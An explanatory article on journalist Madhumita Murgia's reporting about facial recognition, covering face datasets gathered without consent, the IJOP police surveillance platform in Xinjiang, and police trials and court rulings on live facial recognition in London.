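# Madhumita Murgia on facial recognition and state surveillance, from China to Europe

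## Murgia's reporting and where facial recognition gets its faces

Madhumita Murgia is a journalist at the Financial Times (FT) who writes about artificial intelligence and the people it affects. She studied biology at Oxford and worked there on AIDS vaccine research. She found her subject in 2014 as a young editor at Wired UK when, she told Publishers Weekly, she went looking for the profiles that data brokers keep on web users. She joined the FT in 2016 and became its first AI editor in early 2023. Her book *Code Dependent: Living in the Shadow of AI* (2024) mostly leaves aside the makers of AI and follows data labellers in Nairobi, a doctor in rural India, and families in Amsterdam whose sons an algorithm had put on a list of likely offenders. She told Justin Hendrix in *Finding the Humanity in an Automated World* (2024) that her message for such people was "This is your story too".

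Facial recognition is a recurring subject of Murgia's work from 2019 onwards. The software turns an image of a face into a list of numbers and compares that list with stored faces to find or confirm an identity. Border guards use it on passports, and police use it on photographs of suspects and, in some places, on whole crowds. The software has to learn from pictures of real people, and Murgia's reporting on it began with the question of whose pictures they are.

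### How the software works

The US National Academies' report *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) divides the software into a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator. The detector finds a face in the picture, straightens it, crops it and shrinks it, often to as little as 112 by 112 pixels. The feature extractor, a neural network, passes those pixels through many layers of arithmetic to produce a list of numbers that engineers call a template. The comparator takes two templates and returns a similarity score. One common method treats the templates as arrows in a space of many dimensions and gives a higher score when the angle between them is smaller. The score is not a percentage chance that the faces belong to one person. Each developer has its own scale, with some running from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 19,000.

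The operator, often on the vendor's advice, sets the match threshold, which is the lowest score that counts as a match. A false match is a report that two faces belong to the same person when they do not, and a missed match is a failure to connect two pictures of the same person. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, give the usual measures of these errors. The false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that score at or above the threshold, and the missed-match rate (their term is "false non-match rate") is the share of same-person comparisons that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the missed-match rate.

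The same threshold can be safe in one setting and cause problems in another, because the number of comparisons differs so much. A phone or a passport gate makes a one-to-one check, comparing a face with that of the expected person. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) calls this "verification" and uses "identification" for a one-to-many search, in which the software compares one face with a whole database. Live facial recognition runs one-to-many searches continuously. Cameras scan passers-by, and the software immediately compares each face with a watchlist, the set of faces being sought.

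Suppose the false match rate is one in a million, the level at which the US standards agency NIST reports its visa and border tests. A passport gate makes one comparison per traveller, so an impostor would almost never get through. A street camera that checks 10,000 passers-by against a watchlist of 10,000 people makes 100 million comparisons, and would produce about a hundred false matches even if nobody on the list walked past. That assumes the same rate would hold outdoors, which is optimistic. The National Academies report that the leading algorithms of 2023 found the right entry in 99.9 per cent of searches of 12 million mugshots, but that accuracy falls sharply when the subject does not cooperate with the photographer. Detectives often set no minimum similarity score. The software returns the most similar faces in the database, whether or not the person they want is in it, and an officer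 chooses among them.

The hard part is making the network ignore everything about a picture except who is in it. Developers do this by training it on many labelled photographs of the same people in different light, at different angles and ages. In 2014, researchers at Facebook greatly improved accuracy with a network trained on between 800 and 1,200 photographs of each of 4,030 people, and the rest of the industry followed. According to the National Academies, an ideal collection would have millions of people and thousands of varied pictures of each. Such a collection is expensive to buy, so many researchers took pictures from the web instead.

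### Whose faces they were

In April 2019 the FT Magazine published Murgia's (2019) investigation *Who's using your face?* She had worked with Adam Harvey, an American researcher and privacy activist in Berlin. Harvey had gathered more than 300 face datasets, the image collections that developers use to train or test facial recognition software, and had identified some 5,000 academic papers that cite them.

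Her first case is Jillian York, an activist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Harvey texted York to say that he had found her in a US government face dataset. It held nearly a dozen images of her, from 2008 to 2015. Two were photographs a friend had taken at closed meetings. Another half-dozen came from YouTube videos of her talks, on topics including digital privacy.

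The dataset was IARPA Janus Benchmark-C, or IJB-C. A contractor called Noblis compiled it for IARPA, the agency that funds research for the US intelligence services. It contains 21,294 images of about 3,500 people, along with video clips, and its compilers chose subjects from diverse occupations to avoid including only celebrities. The FT confirmed that the dataset included, without their knowledge, three EFF board members, an Al-Jazeera journalist and at least three Middle Eastern political activists, one of them an Egyptian scientist who had taken part in the 2011 Tahrir Square protests.

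York concluded that her face had helped to build the systems the US government uses to look for suspects. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because researchers use IJB-C mainly as a test, and Dai and colleagues list it as one. Developers use the faces in a test set to measure how well a network performs, not to train it. Harvey argues in *Microsoft Celeb*, on the website Exposing.ai, that developers tune their systems to the test results, so test faces shape the product too. That seems right, though the influence is less direct than York feared. Test and training sets can also overlap. When Dai and colleagues searched WebFace42M, a training collection of 42 million web images, they estimated that it included about one in ten of IJB-C's subjects, even though WebFace42M's makers had tried to remove the overlap.

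Snapshots of York goofing around with friends were useful to an intelligence agency because they were unposed. In the 1990s the US defence department had paid military personnel to pose in studios. By 2007 researchers had realised that software trained on studio portraits would fail in the street, and they began to look for images "in the wild", meaning blurred, unposed and badly lit ones. That year the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, released Labeled Faces in the Wild, about 13,000 pictures from online news stories, each face labelled with a name. It became the most popular benchmark in the field, and researchers learned from it that the internet would supply as many faces as they liked.

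Photos from the internet also began to seem too tidy, since people choose and edit the pictures they post. Terry Boult, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, Colorado Springs, pointed a long-range surveillance camera at a campus pavement on 20 days between February 2012 and September 2013 and photographed about 1,700 students without their knowledge. He wanted them unaware because people who do not know about a camera look down at their phones and, in a Colorado winter, wrap themselves in scarves. Boult, whose laboratory had money from the US Navy and IARPA, told Murgia that state law required no permission for filming in a public place as long as he did not know who the students were. He screened applicants for the data and ruled out commercial use, but he let company researchers use it to improve their products provided they published. At least four private companies in Europe,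 China and the US downloaded the data, but none seems to have published anything.

At Duke University in North Carolina, researchers partly funded by the US Army Research Office filmed students with eight cameras. By 2019, 96 institutions had cited the resulting dataset, Duke-MTMC. The team had put up posters around the area, and one of its members, Ergys Ristani, told Murgia that an institutional review board, the committee that vets research on human subjects, had approved the work and that no student had asked to be left out. But in June 2019 the professor responsible apologised in *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), a letter to the student newspaper, The Chronicle. The project had departed from the board's guidance by recording outdoors and by releasing the data without protections.

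The professor also protested, fairly, that the project had studied motion in video and had nothing to do with facial recognition. Duke-MTMC is footage of walking bodies, as is much of Brainwash, Murgia's third case of covert filming. A Stanford team made Brainwash from the livestream of a San Francisco café of that name, and papers from Huawei and Qualcomm cite it. But the makers' purpose did not limit what others did with the footage. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan's 2021 study of nearly 1,000 papers, found that researchers mostly used a spin-off of the Duke footage. The spin-off's makers had cropped the figures from the video, apparently automatically, to test whether software can pick out the same person on different cameras.

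### How the data reached China

By 2019, academics in 21 countries had cited IJB-C and its two predecessors. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that sells facial recognition to the Chinese police, was one of the users. Until April that year it also owned 51 per cent of a security venture in Xinjiang, the region where the state tracks and detains Uyghurs. The National University of Defense Technology, which answers to China's top military body, the Central Military Commission, was another user. In 2018 one of its academics worked on a system for the "more detailed understanding of humans in crowded scenes", using data that included the first IJB set. The university also used a Facebook dataset of more than 37,000 pictures from personal Flickr albums, including children's faces, to improve video surveillance. Facebook told Murgia that it had never collaborated with the Chinese government on facial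 recognition, but the pictures were freely available without its collaboration.

A paper that names a dataset is good evidence that a laboratory had and used the pictures, but weak evidence that the software behind any particular camera in Xinjiang was trained on them, because companies do not publish what they trained their products on. Murgia carefully writes that the faces "may have contributed" to commercial products and surveillance technologies. The stronger claim, that York's face or a Duke student's gait helped to catch a Uyghur, remains a guess.

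### Consent and the case for open data

For images from the web, the researchers relied on Creative Commons licences instead of consent. These are standard notices that let others copy and reuse a work, but they are granted by the work's owner, who is normally the photographer. York's friend could license the photographs but could not consent on York's behalf to the use of York's face. Ryan Merkley, then chief executive of Creative Commons, wrote in March 2019 that the licences unlock copyright and that copyright "is not a good tool to protect individual privacy". People who had ticked a box on Flickr years earlier also had no reason to expect military research, and the café customers and the Colorado students had not uploaded anything.

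The researchers argued that if nobody could share face datasets, only companies with huge photo collections of their own could build good software. Karl Ricanek, a professor at the University of North Carolina Wilmington who had made two public face datasets, told Murgia, "I’m not worried about government, I’m worried about Google and Facebook". The size of the companies' datasets supports this part of the researchers' defence. *Beyond Real Faces*, by Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2025), lists Facebook's private training set of 2015 as 500 million images of 10 million people and Google's as 200 million images of 8 million. The largest public set a year later had 10 million images of 100,000 people.

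The weakness of this argument is that open data helped SenseTime and the defence university as well as university laboratories. Even Facebook, which already had a vast store of private photographs, went to Flickr for more. The other half of the defence was that face analysis might one day detect dementia or type 2 diabetes, or notice that a driver is falling asleep. That may be true, but a collection of names and faces without diagnoses seems a poor starting point for medical research.

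### Microsoft withdraws MS-Celeb-1M

That largest public set was MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft had released in 2016. In June 2019 Murgia reported in the FT that Microsoft had quietly taken it offline. The Irish Times also ran the full text, as *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*, and Fortune (2019) covered the story on 7 June. Duke and Stanford had also withdrawn their datasets. Microsoft said it had closed the site "because the research challenge is over" and that the employee who ran it had since left. Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, suspected a legal motive, since EU data protection law puts special limits on using biometric data to identify people. Peng and colleagues point out that the end of a challenge is not a common reason to delete a dataset, and that the deletion came days after critical press reports.

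Harvey counted 798 journalists among the "celebrities". The FT report also named the writers Kim Zetter, Adrian Chen and Shoshana Zuboff and the former US trade commissioner Julie Brill as people in the dataset. Microsoft had distributed pictures of 100,000 people and a target list of a million names. But Harvey's table lists all four, as well as York, without a picture count, which suggests that Microsoft gave out only their names. This was hardly better for them, because others could use the list to collect their faces. Researchers from SenseTime's joint laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong entered the names into search engines and collected about 7 million images of another 285,000 people.

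Harvey told the FT that "You can’t make a data set disappear", and later events support him. Within days of the June report the files were back on a file-sharing network. In November 2019 Microsoft researchers published a paper that used the dataset, and re-released a smaller version. Peng and colleagues took a one-in-five sample of papers and found 54 from 2020 that used MS-Celeb-1M or something made from it, and 73 that used the Duke footage, so the true totals were probably around 270 and 365. They also found 21 online repositories of models already trained on MS-Celeb-1M, which a company can download and use without handling the photographs. Microsoft had allowed only non-commercial research, yet 18 of the 21 carried licences that permit commercial use.

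By 2025 the original authors had stopped distributing 10 of the 13 once-public training sets in Borsukiewicz and colleagues' table. One of the three still available was MS1MV2, a cleaned-up copy of MS-Celeb-1M. MS1MV3, a further cleaned version, has 5.18 million images of 93,431 people. In October 2026 Dias, Pinto and colleagues, in *Different Defects, Different Effects* (2026), were still training networks on MS1MV3 and working out how to clean it further. Two other papers from that year show some unease. *FunFace* (2026) notes that Microsoft withdrew the data but uses it anyway to allow fair comparison with earlier work. *How Private is Private?* (2026), a study of methods for disguising faces, acknowledges that nobody asked the people in the pictures. The major computer vision conferences now caution against using withdrawn data, but researchers who follow that advice lose the usual basis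 for comparing their results with other work.

Training facial recognition software on artificial faces may avoid the problem of consent. Borsukiewicz and colleagues report that software trained on the best synthetic dataset reached 95.67 per cent accuracy on standard tests, against 94.70 per cent with CASIA-WebFace, an older and fairly small set of real faces. However, the synthetic dataset's makers have kept it private, and a generator trained on real photographs still raises the problem of consent for those photographs.

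### Karl Ricanek changes his mind, in part

*Code Dependent* includes a long portrait of Ricanek, who had defended open data in 2019. The Walrus published it as an excerpt. Ricanek, a Black engineer, first worked on navigation software for US Navy submarines and switched to faces when he became an academic. After 11 September 2001 he received military funding for software that could recognise masked faces, children's faces and faces as they age. Police used his systems to identify trafficked children and the gangster Whitey Bulger. He founded a company that estimated life expectancy from faces for insurers, and imagined a mirror that would warn its owner of Parkinson's disease.

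For years, Murgia writes, Ricanek brushed criticism aside. He rarely sat on ethics boards, which he thought slow and bureaucratic, and he called critics of facial recognition "social justice warriors" who had never built any. In her telling, his resistance wore down as the technology spread to protests and ordinary policing, and as police arrested Black men because of false matches. He had experienced police suspicion himself. In 1995, when he was newly employed by the defence department, an officer in Rhode Island pulled him over in his first nice car and asked how he could afford it.

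"I think I used to believe that I create technology," he told Murgia, "and other smart people deal with policy issues." Now, he said, he had to think much harder about what he was doing, and he knew that others might turn his own work against him. He still held that "the problem that we have is not the algorithms but the humans", by which he meant officers who already believe a suspect guilty and treat the computer's result as confirmation. Murgia herself raises his old worry about companies in the book, describing firms with far more face data than any professor that take half-finished systems out of the universities and sell them to police. But he no longer trusted the state as easily as he had in 2019, when he said that the US government "at least has a good mission".

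## How police surveillance works in Xinjiang, and the activist who exposed it

The last three chapters of *Code Dependent* are about resistance. Some of it is small, such as the tricks gig workers use to get better jobs from the algorithm that manages them. The riskiest is the work of Maya Wang, a Chinese activist at Human Rights Watch, who investigated the computer system that helps police in Xinjiang decide whom to question and detain. On the Intelligence Squared podcast *The Long Shadow of AI, with Madhumita Murgia* (2024), Murgia said that Wang had to leave Hong Kong, where she was based, and now works from the United States. Murgia's publisher describes Wang as "in exile". Wang was a senior China researcher when she did this work, and Human Rights Watch (2026) now lists her as deputy Asia director.

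Xinjiang is a region of north-west China about a third the size of Western Europe. About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live there. From late 2016 the authorities detained an estimated one million of them in "political education" camps, where inmates recited patriotic slogans and studied Mandarin, which some already spoke fluently. Wang studied the police's Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines records on residents and flags people for investigation.

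### Taking the police app apart

Human Rights Watch first described the IJOP in February 2018, relying largely on government procurement documents. Early that year it obtained a copy of the mobile app that officers use to communicate with the platform. Later in 2018 Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered the app, taking the software apart to see what data it holds and how it works. Wang wrote up the results in Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in May 2019. The team read the source code for pages that would not load and recreated dozens of the app's screens, and a man who knew the app recognised the screenshots.

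The researchers had no username or password and never connected to the police servers, so they could see the forms that officers fill in but none of the completed ones. They could not learn from the code how many people the police had flagged, how many of those went to a camp, or how the central platform chooses whom to flag, a process Wang calls "largely a black box". They also had only one version of the app, from November 2017. But the app's drop-down menus are very good evidence of what officials wanted to know, and they do not depend on a witness's memory.

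Murgia was less precise when she told Intelligence Squared that Wang had uncovered the system, and that Wang found the app by trawling the internet and then decoded it. Human Rights Watch does not disclose where it got its copy, and it credits the decoding to Cure53, guided by Human Rights Watch's information security director, Seamus Tuohy. The system's existence was already public, because the state-owned military contractor CETC had announced at a press conference in March 2016 that it would build a program to collate citizens' everyday behaviour and predict terrorism. Wang and her colleagues revealed which everyday behaviour the police were looking for.

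### What the police collect

The IJOP links the data it holds on a person to their national identity card number. Officers use the app on the street, on home visits and inside the camps to enter details such as height, blood type, political affiliation and the colour of a car. Much of the rest comes automatically from street cameras, checkpoints, the entry systems of housing compounds and schools, and "wifi sniffers", devices that pick up the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. The platform also draws on records of parcels and electricity use. Since July 2016 drivers in Xinjiang have had to swipe an identity card to buy petrol, while equipment at the station entrance reads the number plate.

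Much of this depends on the work of officials. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 of them from government agencies and state companies to visit and watch residents. Another campaign, "Becoming Family", began in October 2016 and requires officials to stay in Muslim homes regularly. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that a family can refuse. The officials enter what they learn into the IJOP app or one of at least two others. One official lamented that colleagues had worked so hard to keep up that "their eyes are so tired and reddened".

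The app monitors these officials too. It records their location with each submission and scores them on how well they complete their tasks. Officials from ethnic minorities have particular reason to comply, because the authorities also detain officials they consider disloyal under the same campaign.

### From a flag to a camp

Much of the processing seems simple. Wang describes it as conditional statements of the form "if a, then b." If the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner, the platform sends an officer to find out why. The officer picks a reason from a menu, such as that a relative lent the car or that the sale paperwork is unfinished. If a household uses an "unusual" amount of electricity, the officer can record a new appliance, a renovation, a farmer's needs, tools with no reasonable domestic use, or no explanation at all. The officer then notes whether the police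 should investigate further.

Other departures from "normal" include a phone dropping off the network, leaving one's registered district without permission, and staying abroad "for too long". The app lists 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, Viber and many virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get round China's internet censorship. It also lists preaching the Quran without authorisation, donating to mosques, and "not socializing with neighbors, often avoiding using the front door".

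A person can attract suspicion without doing anything, because the platform also flags relationships. Officers have to investigate the relatives of people who have opened a new phone account, who left the country three days ago, or whom nobody can reach. This exposes a very large number of people to investigation, since most families must contain somebody who has changed their number.

The mildest outcome is a visit and more questions. At checkpoints, the platform can flag a person as "matched" and instruct officers to collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or make an arrest immediately. It also restricts movement to varying degrees. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved around freely for a week after his release from a police detention centre. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. Police told him to keep away from public places and explained, "They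 update the list every day". Wang compares the result to invisible fences. The state can confine the people it distrusts while letting everyone else travel to work, which the economy needs.

The authorities sent others to camps. Officers found WhatsApp on the phone of a man who travelled regularly between Xinjiang and the country where his wife lived. He explained that new phones in her country came with it installed, and his wife sent the receipt when the officers asked for it. The authorities took him away shortly afterwards.

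Leaked documents give some idea of the scale. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press (AP) investigation, reports that the IJOP flagged 24,412 people as "suspicious" in a single week of 2017, and that the authorities detained most of them. Six former officers and administrators told AP about arrest quotas. If there were quotas, the software only had to produce enough names to fill them, whether or not those people were dangerous.

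### What facial recognition adds

Facial recognition is a smaller part of this surveillance than many people assume. The app uses it for one-to-one checks, comparing the photograph on an identity document with the holder's face or with another document. Human Rights Watch at first attributed this function to Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. It later issued a correction, explaining that the Face++ code was part of the log-in page and did not work.

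Facial recognition matters more at checkpoints and on the street, where it links a person to their file. People can leave a phone at home or borrow an ID card, but they cannot easily change their face. The police use all three, and some checkpoints have "data doors" that openly scan faces and cards while collecting the identifying numbers of people's phones without telling them.

In *The robots are watching us*, Wang (2020) tells the story of Yueming Zhou, a student who had grown up in a Western country and was visiting family in Xinjiang. Police detained her because she had used a VPN to reach her university's website and sign up for classes. She spent five months in a camp. After her release, cameras scanned her face at street crossings, and she saw red squares around pedestrians' faces on a screen in the police station. When she went to see a film, her identity card set off an alert.

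ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) probably tells the same woman's story, under the name Vera Zhou. At a mall in the summer of 2019, she put her card on the scanner, looked into the camera, and set off the alarm. She usually claimed she had left her card at home and acted like a rich student from the Han majority who couldn't be bothered with security, but this time she forgot. Her act could get her through, which suggests that the gate depended heavily on the card and on the guards' assumptions about who looked suspicious. The police chose her for detention by monitoring her phone, without using facial recognition. The cameras helped to enforce the restrictions afterwards.

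A former Xinjiang police officer told AP that the cameras often misidentified people, as he discovered when he checked their identity cards. An officer could correct a false match in a minute, but it was much harder to correct a file that listed someone as untrustworthy. Nureli Abliz, an engineer who had worked for the Xinjiang government, told AP that officers learned that "computers cannot lie", and many followed the software out of fear. Engineers once rushed to fix a bug so that hundreds of people whom the software had wrongly classed as high-risk could go free.

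### The counter-terrorism defence

The Chinese government presents all this as a defence against the "three forces" of separatism, terrorism and extremism. Riots in the regional capital, Urumqi, killed hundreds of people in 2009, and in 2014 bombers struck a railway station and a market there. In March 2019 the government claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. The Xinjiang government told AP that it uses surveillance to "prevent and combat terrorist and criminal activity", respects privacy and targets no ethnic group. It added that Western countries use the same technology.

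Human Rights Watch accepts that there were violent incidents, but points out that the state's control of information makes them hard to assess. It mainly argues that most of the behaviour on the app's lists has no clear connection with terrorism. A few entries do direct officers to look for violent videos and the families of suicide bombers, but many others concern petrol, parcels and phone contracts. Chinese law also defines extremism broadly enough to include an "abnormal" beard. Wang also argues that much of the surveillance violates Chinese law. No Chinese statute makes it a crime to use WhatsApp or limits how long a citizen may stay abroad, and police are supposed to have a warrant before they search a phone.

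Locking people up over their answers to police questions is not justified, even if, as a defender of the system could argue, the police have to ask about ordinary things like a borrowed car or a new SIM card because a terrorist plot leaves no other traces. The number of people flagged is also hard to reconcile with a search for terrorists. In that one week of 2017, the IJOP flagged nearly twice as many people as the government says it arrested for terrorism in about five years.

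The claim about ethnicity is partly right about the app. Most of the app's categories are neutral, and it appears to gather data on everyone in the region. But AP found that administrators often graded residents on a 100-point scale and deducted points for being Uyghur.

On 31 August 2022 the UN human rights office published its own assessment, which found serious violations and concluded that they "may constitute" crimes against humanity. Human Rights Watch says that they are crimes against humanity. Beijing dismissed the assessment. In Amnesty International's *China* (2025), families of detainees describe continued suffering three years later. The UN High Commissioner, Volker Türk, said in February 2026 that he regretted China's lack of follow-up, but his office has given no substantive public update on Xinjiang since 2022.

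### Who supplied the police

Kang's investigation drew on a large leak of emails and data from Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company. According to The Independent, the freelance journalist Yael Grauer obtained the material, and AP reporters checked it by searching phone numbers and comparing it with public records.

AP concluded that Landasoft's software powered the IJOP. Based on procurement notices, Human Rights Watch had named a CETC subsidiary as the supplier. It also found that another CETC company had developed the app. Both AP and Human Rights Watch could be right, since large police systems usually have several contractors, but neither account explains how the companies divided the work.

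Landasoft had earlier sold i2, an IBM program for analysing police intelligence, and AP reports that it spent years selling the program to Xinjiang's police. One of Landasoft's project managers wrote in an email that the "platform is developed based on i2". IBM says that it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and has no record of any sale of i2 to Xinjiang's police. The Landasoft contracts that AP describes date from autumn 2015. If IBM's account is right, Landasoft copied an American product and sold the copy without IBM's involvement.

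Other American companies sold more general products. Oracle and Microsoft supplied server and database software, and Nvidia and Intel worked with China's three biggest surveillance companies to add AI to cameras until sanctions stopped them. Dell hosted an industry summit in Urumqi in 2019. As late as 2022, Dell and VMware, then its subsidiary, sold storage and cloud software to police in Tibet and Xinjiang, or to bodies that give them data. Dell, Intel and IBM say they follow export rules, and Microsoft says it found no evidence that it knowingly sold to the military or police as part of updates to the national policing system. Raj Bhala, an expert in trade law at the University of Kansas, told AP that such issues fall into a legal grey area. Sanctions experts pointed out to AP that the American ban on police equipment for China, imposed after the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, does not account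 for newer or general-purpose technology.

AP goes further and claims that American technology "allowed" the mass detentions. There is strong evidence that the products were there, but it is harder to know what would have happened without them. Engineers told AP that Xinjiang's police preferred Chinese hardware but could not replace foreign software, which performed better and fitted their existing systems. That supports AP's claim for 2016 and 2017, but it is less true today because American sales fell sharply from 2019 and Chinese companies filled much of the gap.

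Kondi (2026), in *Monitoring the Frontier*, a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, used government and company records to trace who supplies surveillance equipment in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, put the number of records at more than 300,000. Police bureaus are the main buyers, and they are acquiring AI tools that identify people by their bodies. They buy mostly through domestic distributors, especially the three largest telecoms companies. Much of the equipment comes from Chinese manufacturers already under US sanctions, such as Hikvision. Foreign companies remain in the supply chain, but Kondi concludes that sanctions on named foreign manufacturers are becoming less effective as China's own industry grows.

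### Xinjiang since the camps

Some of the camps appear to have closed. But ten years after the crackdown intensified, Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims were still in prison, according to available official figures. It cited a May 2026 analysis by the FT, Murgia's newspaper, which found that Xinjiang appears to have more prison capacity per person than anywhere else in the world.

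China now lets some Uyghurs with foreign passports visit. Human Rights Watch (2026) interviewed 11 Uyghur Australians in April and May, some of whom had recently made the trip. Their relatives first had to ask the local authorities for permission. One visitor had to check in at a government-designated hotel before going to the family home, and visitors had to report what they did each day. Police interrogated one man more than a dozen times, once for over seven hours. They wanted the addresses of prominent activists in Australia, and when he said he did not have them, they asked him to photograph people at community events after he got home. They told him, "We know it is difficult for you and looks suspicious, but you can try."

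These interviews are good evidence that close surveillance continues, but they mostly describe people watching other people. They do not show whether the IJOP still works as it did in 2017.

### Pressure on activists abroad

Uyghurs in other countries have had similar approaches. On 15 January 2026 a man who said he was an official from Urumqi phoned Abdurahman Tohti, an activist in Paris. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that the Chinese authorities tried to pressure Tohti and another activist in Paris, and asked one of them to spy on other Uyghurs in France. The method is cheap and needs no advanced technology, because the state controls whether people abroad can speak to their parents and children. One Uyghur in Australia told Human Rights Watch that officials came to his family's house to supervise a call. Another said that relatives had left him out of their weddings in Australia because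 he was politically active. Since July 2026 China has also claimed authority, under a new law on "ethnic unity", over people outside the country who "incite ethnic division".

Critics from Hong Kong, where Wang used to work, face a cruder kind of harassment. In December 2025 Carmen Lau and Ted Hui, exiled activists wanted in Hong Kong, revealed that someone was distributing sexually explicit deepfakes of them and their families in Britain and Australia. Police in both countries failed to trace the source, and Human Rights Watch (2025) does not identify it. The link with Beijing is firmer in a 2024 case, in which investigators traced threatening posts about the teenage daughter of Deng Yuwen, a critic living in the United States, to China's security agencies. In May 2026 a campaign of AI-generated sexualised images against Laura Harth, a human rights researcher in Europe, became public. MERICS,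 a German research institute on China, attributes the campaign to Beijing.

Murgia told Intelligence Squared that Wang is "genuinely risking her life". She met Wang several times and asked whether she thought she was making any difference against an institution as powerful as the Chinese Communist Party, and whether the work was worth it. Wang replied that she wondered about this herself on many days but felt compelled to do it. She said that she might seem to be alone but never had been, and in Murgia's paraphrase there was "a whole boatload of people rowing in the same direction". For the IJOP investigation, those people included Greg Walton, a security expert who volunteered many hours, an outside reviewer who did not want to be named, and the people from Xinjiang who told Wang's organisation what had happened to them.

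## Facial recognition in democracies: Britain, the European Union, the United States and India

The Xinjiang government's remark that Western countries use the same technology is at least partly true. In August 2019, Murgia wrote in the FT about London as a test case for facial recognition in democracies. She covered a police trial of the technology in Romford, on the city's eastern edge, and asked whether citizens can consent to this kind of surveillance.

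### The London trials

The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, held ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. The Met's planning documents described the technology as a "more efficient and less intrusive means" of finding wanted people in public places. Two academics, Fussey and Murray, watched the last six trials from the control rooms and on the street. In their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), published by a University of Essex project, they counted 42 alerts that they could analyse. Officers dismissed 16 as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, eight were on the watchlist and 14 were not.

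Eight of the 42 matches were confirmed as correct, or 19 per cent. This may slightly understate the software's accuracy, because nobody checked the identity of the 16 people whom officers dismissed or the four who got away. But almost two-thirds of the completed stops were mistakes, even though an officer had compared the two pictures before each one. Fussey and Murray noticed a "presumption to intervene" once the computer had raised an alert.

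The watchlists also mixed different meanings of "wanted". It could mean that a court had issued a warrant, or only that the police wanted to question someone. Some records were out of date. In a few cases the software flagged people for a serious offence that the courts had already dealt with, and officers arrested them for a lesser offence that would probably not have put them on the list.

The Met was running an experiment and a police operation at the same time, which complicated consent, because people who avoid a police camera, as research subjects would be free to do, may look suspicious. Berlin had avoided this problem by testing the technology with a watchlist of volunteers. The Met puts up signs, but *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) describes cameras outside stations and shopping centres where people are already in range by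 the time they can read the signs. Garbett is a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the Met to stop using the technology.

It is hard to see how individuals could consent under these conditions. The public could have consented collectively through Parliament, but Parliament had passed no law on the subject. Fussey and Murray thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful.

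### King's Cross

Also in August 2019, the FT revealed that a private landowner had installed facial recognition on the 67-acre estate around King's Cross station. According to BBC News' *Data regulator probes King's Cross facial recognition tech*, the developer, Argent, said it used the technology to "ensure public safety" but did not say how long it had done so or on what legal basis. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, opened an investigation.

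The estate's owners said on 2 September that two cameras had used facial recognition between May 2016 and March 2018, according to Research Live's *Facial recognition tech ‘not currently used’ at King’s Cross*. The owners said they had then deleted the data. If their dates are right, the system had been off for well over a year when the FT exposed it, although Argent had spoken of it in the present tense.

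The owners also said that they had run the system to help the Met and the British Transport Police. Both forces denied knowing about this, and both later had to retract their denials. Research Live (2019) reported on 6 September that the transport police had admitted that local officers shared pictures of a small number of convicted offenders. The Met acknowledged in BBC News' *Met Police gave images for King's Cross facial recognition scans* that its denial was "incorrect". Silicon UK's *Met Police ‘Provided Seven Images’ For King’s Cross Face Recognition Scheme* reported that the Met had supplied seven images and had made a new sharing agreement at the start of 2019, but had not yet sent any pictures under that agreement.

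Seven pictures is a small number, and it is more worrying that the Met misinformed the mayor because the deal had been struck locally without headquarters' knowledge. BBC News' *Met police admits it lacks records of King's Cross face matches* reports that London's deputy mayor for policing said the force had since told its local units to make no such agreements. Argent abandoned its plan for a more advanced system. The ICO sent the estate a letter in 2019 with the outcome of its investigation. ICO's *IC-389598-Z4N3* (2025), an entry in the regulator's disclosure log, records that the ICO answered a request for the letter in June 2025 but withheld some of the information.

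### Bridges and Thompson

The first important court case came from Wales. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed that South Wales Police had scanned his face at least twice, once at a protest against the arms trade. The Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in 2020. Ball (2026), in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*, explains that the force's rules were too vague about who could go on a watchlist and where officers could use the cameras, and that the force had done too little to guard against racial and gender bias. But the court accepted that a police force's own policy could in principle be a sufficient legal basis, so forces needed better policies but did not have to wait for a new law.

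The Met's revised policy came before the High Court in 2026. One of the claimants was Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who volunteers with a group that helps young people affected by violence. In February 2024 the software flagged him near London Bridge as a man wanted for a serious assault. The wanted man was Thompson's brother, and Thompson was the victim of the assault. Officers questioned him for about half an hour and threatened to arrest him when he would not give fingerprints.

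In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court dismissed the challenge to the police policy on live facial recognition. The policy allows the technology only in crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests that a particular person will be present. The judges held that these limits, with the rules on watchlists and senior authorisation, were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

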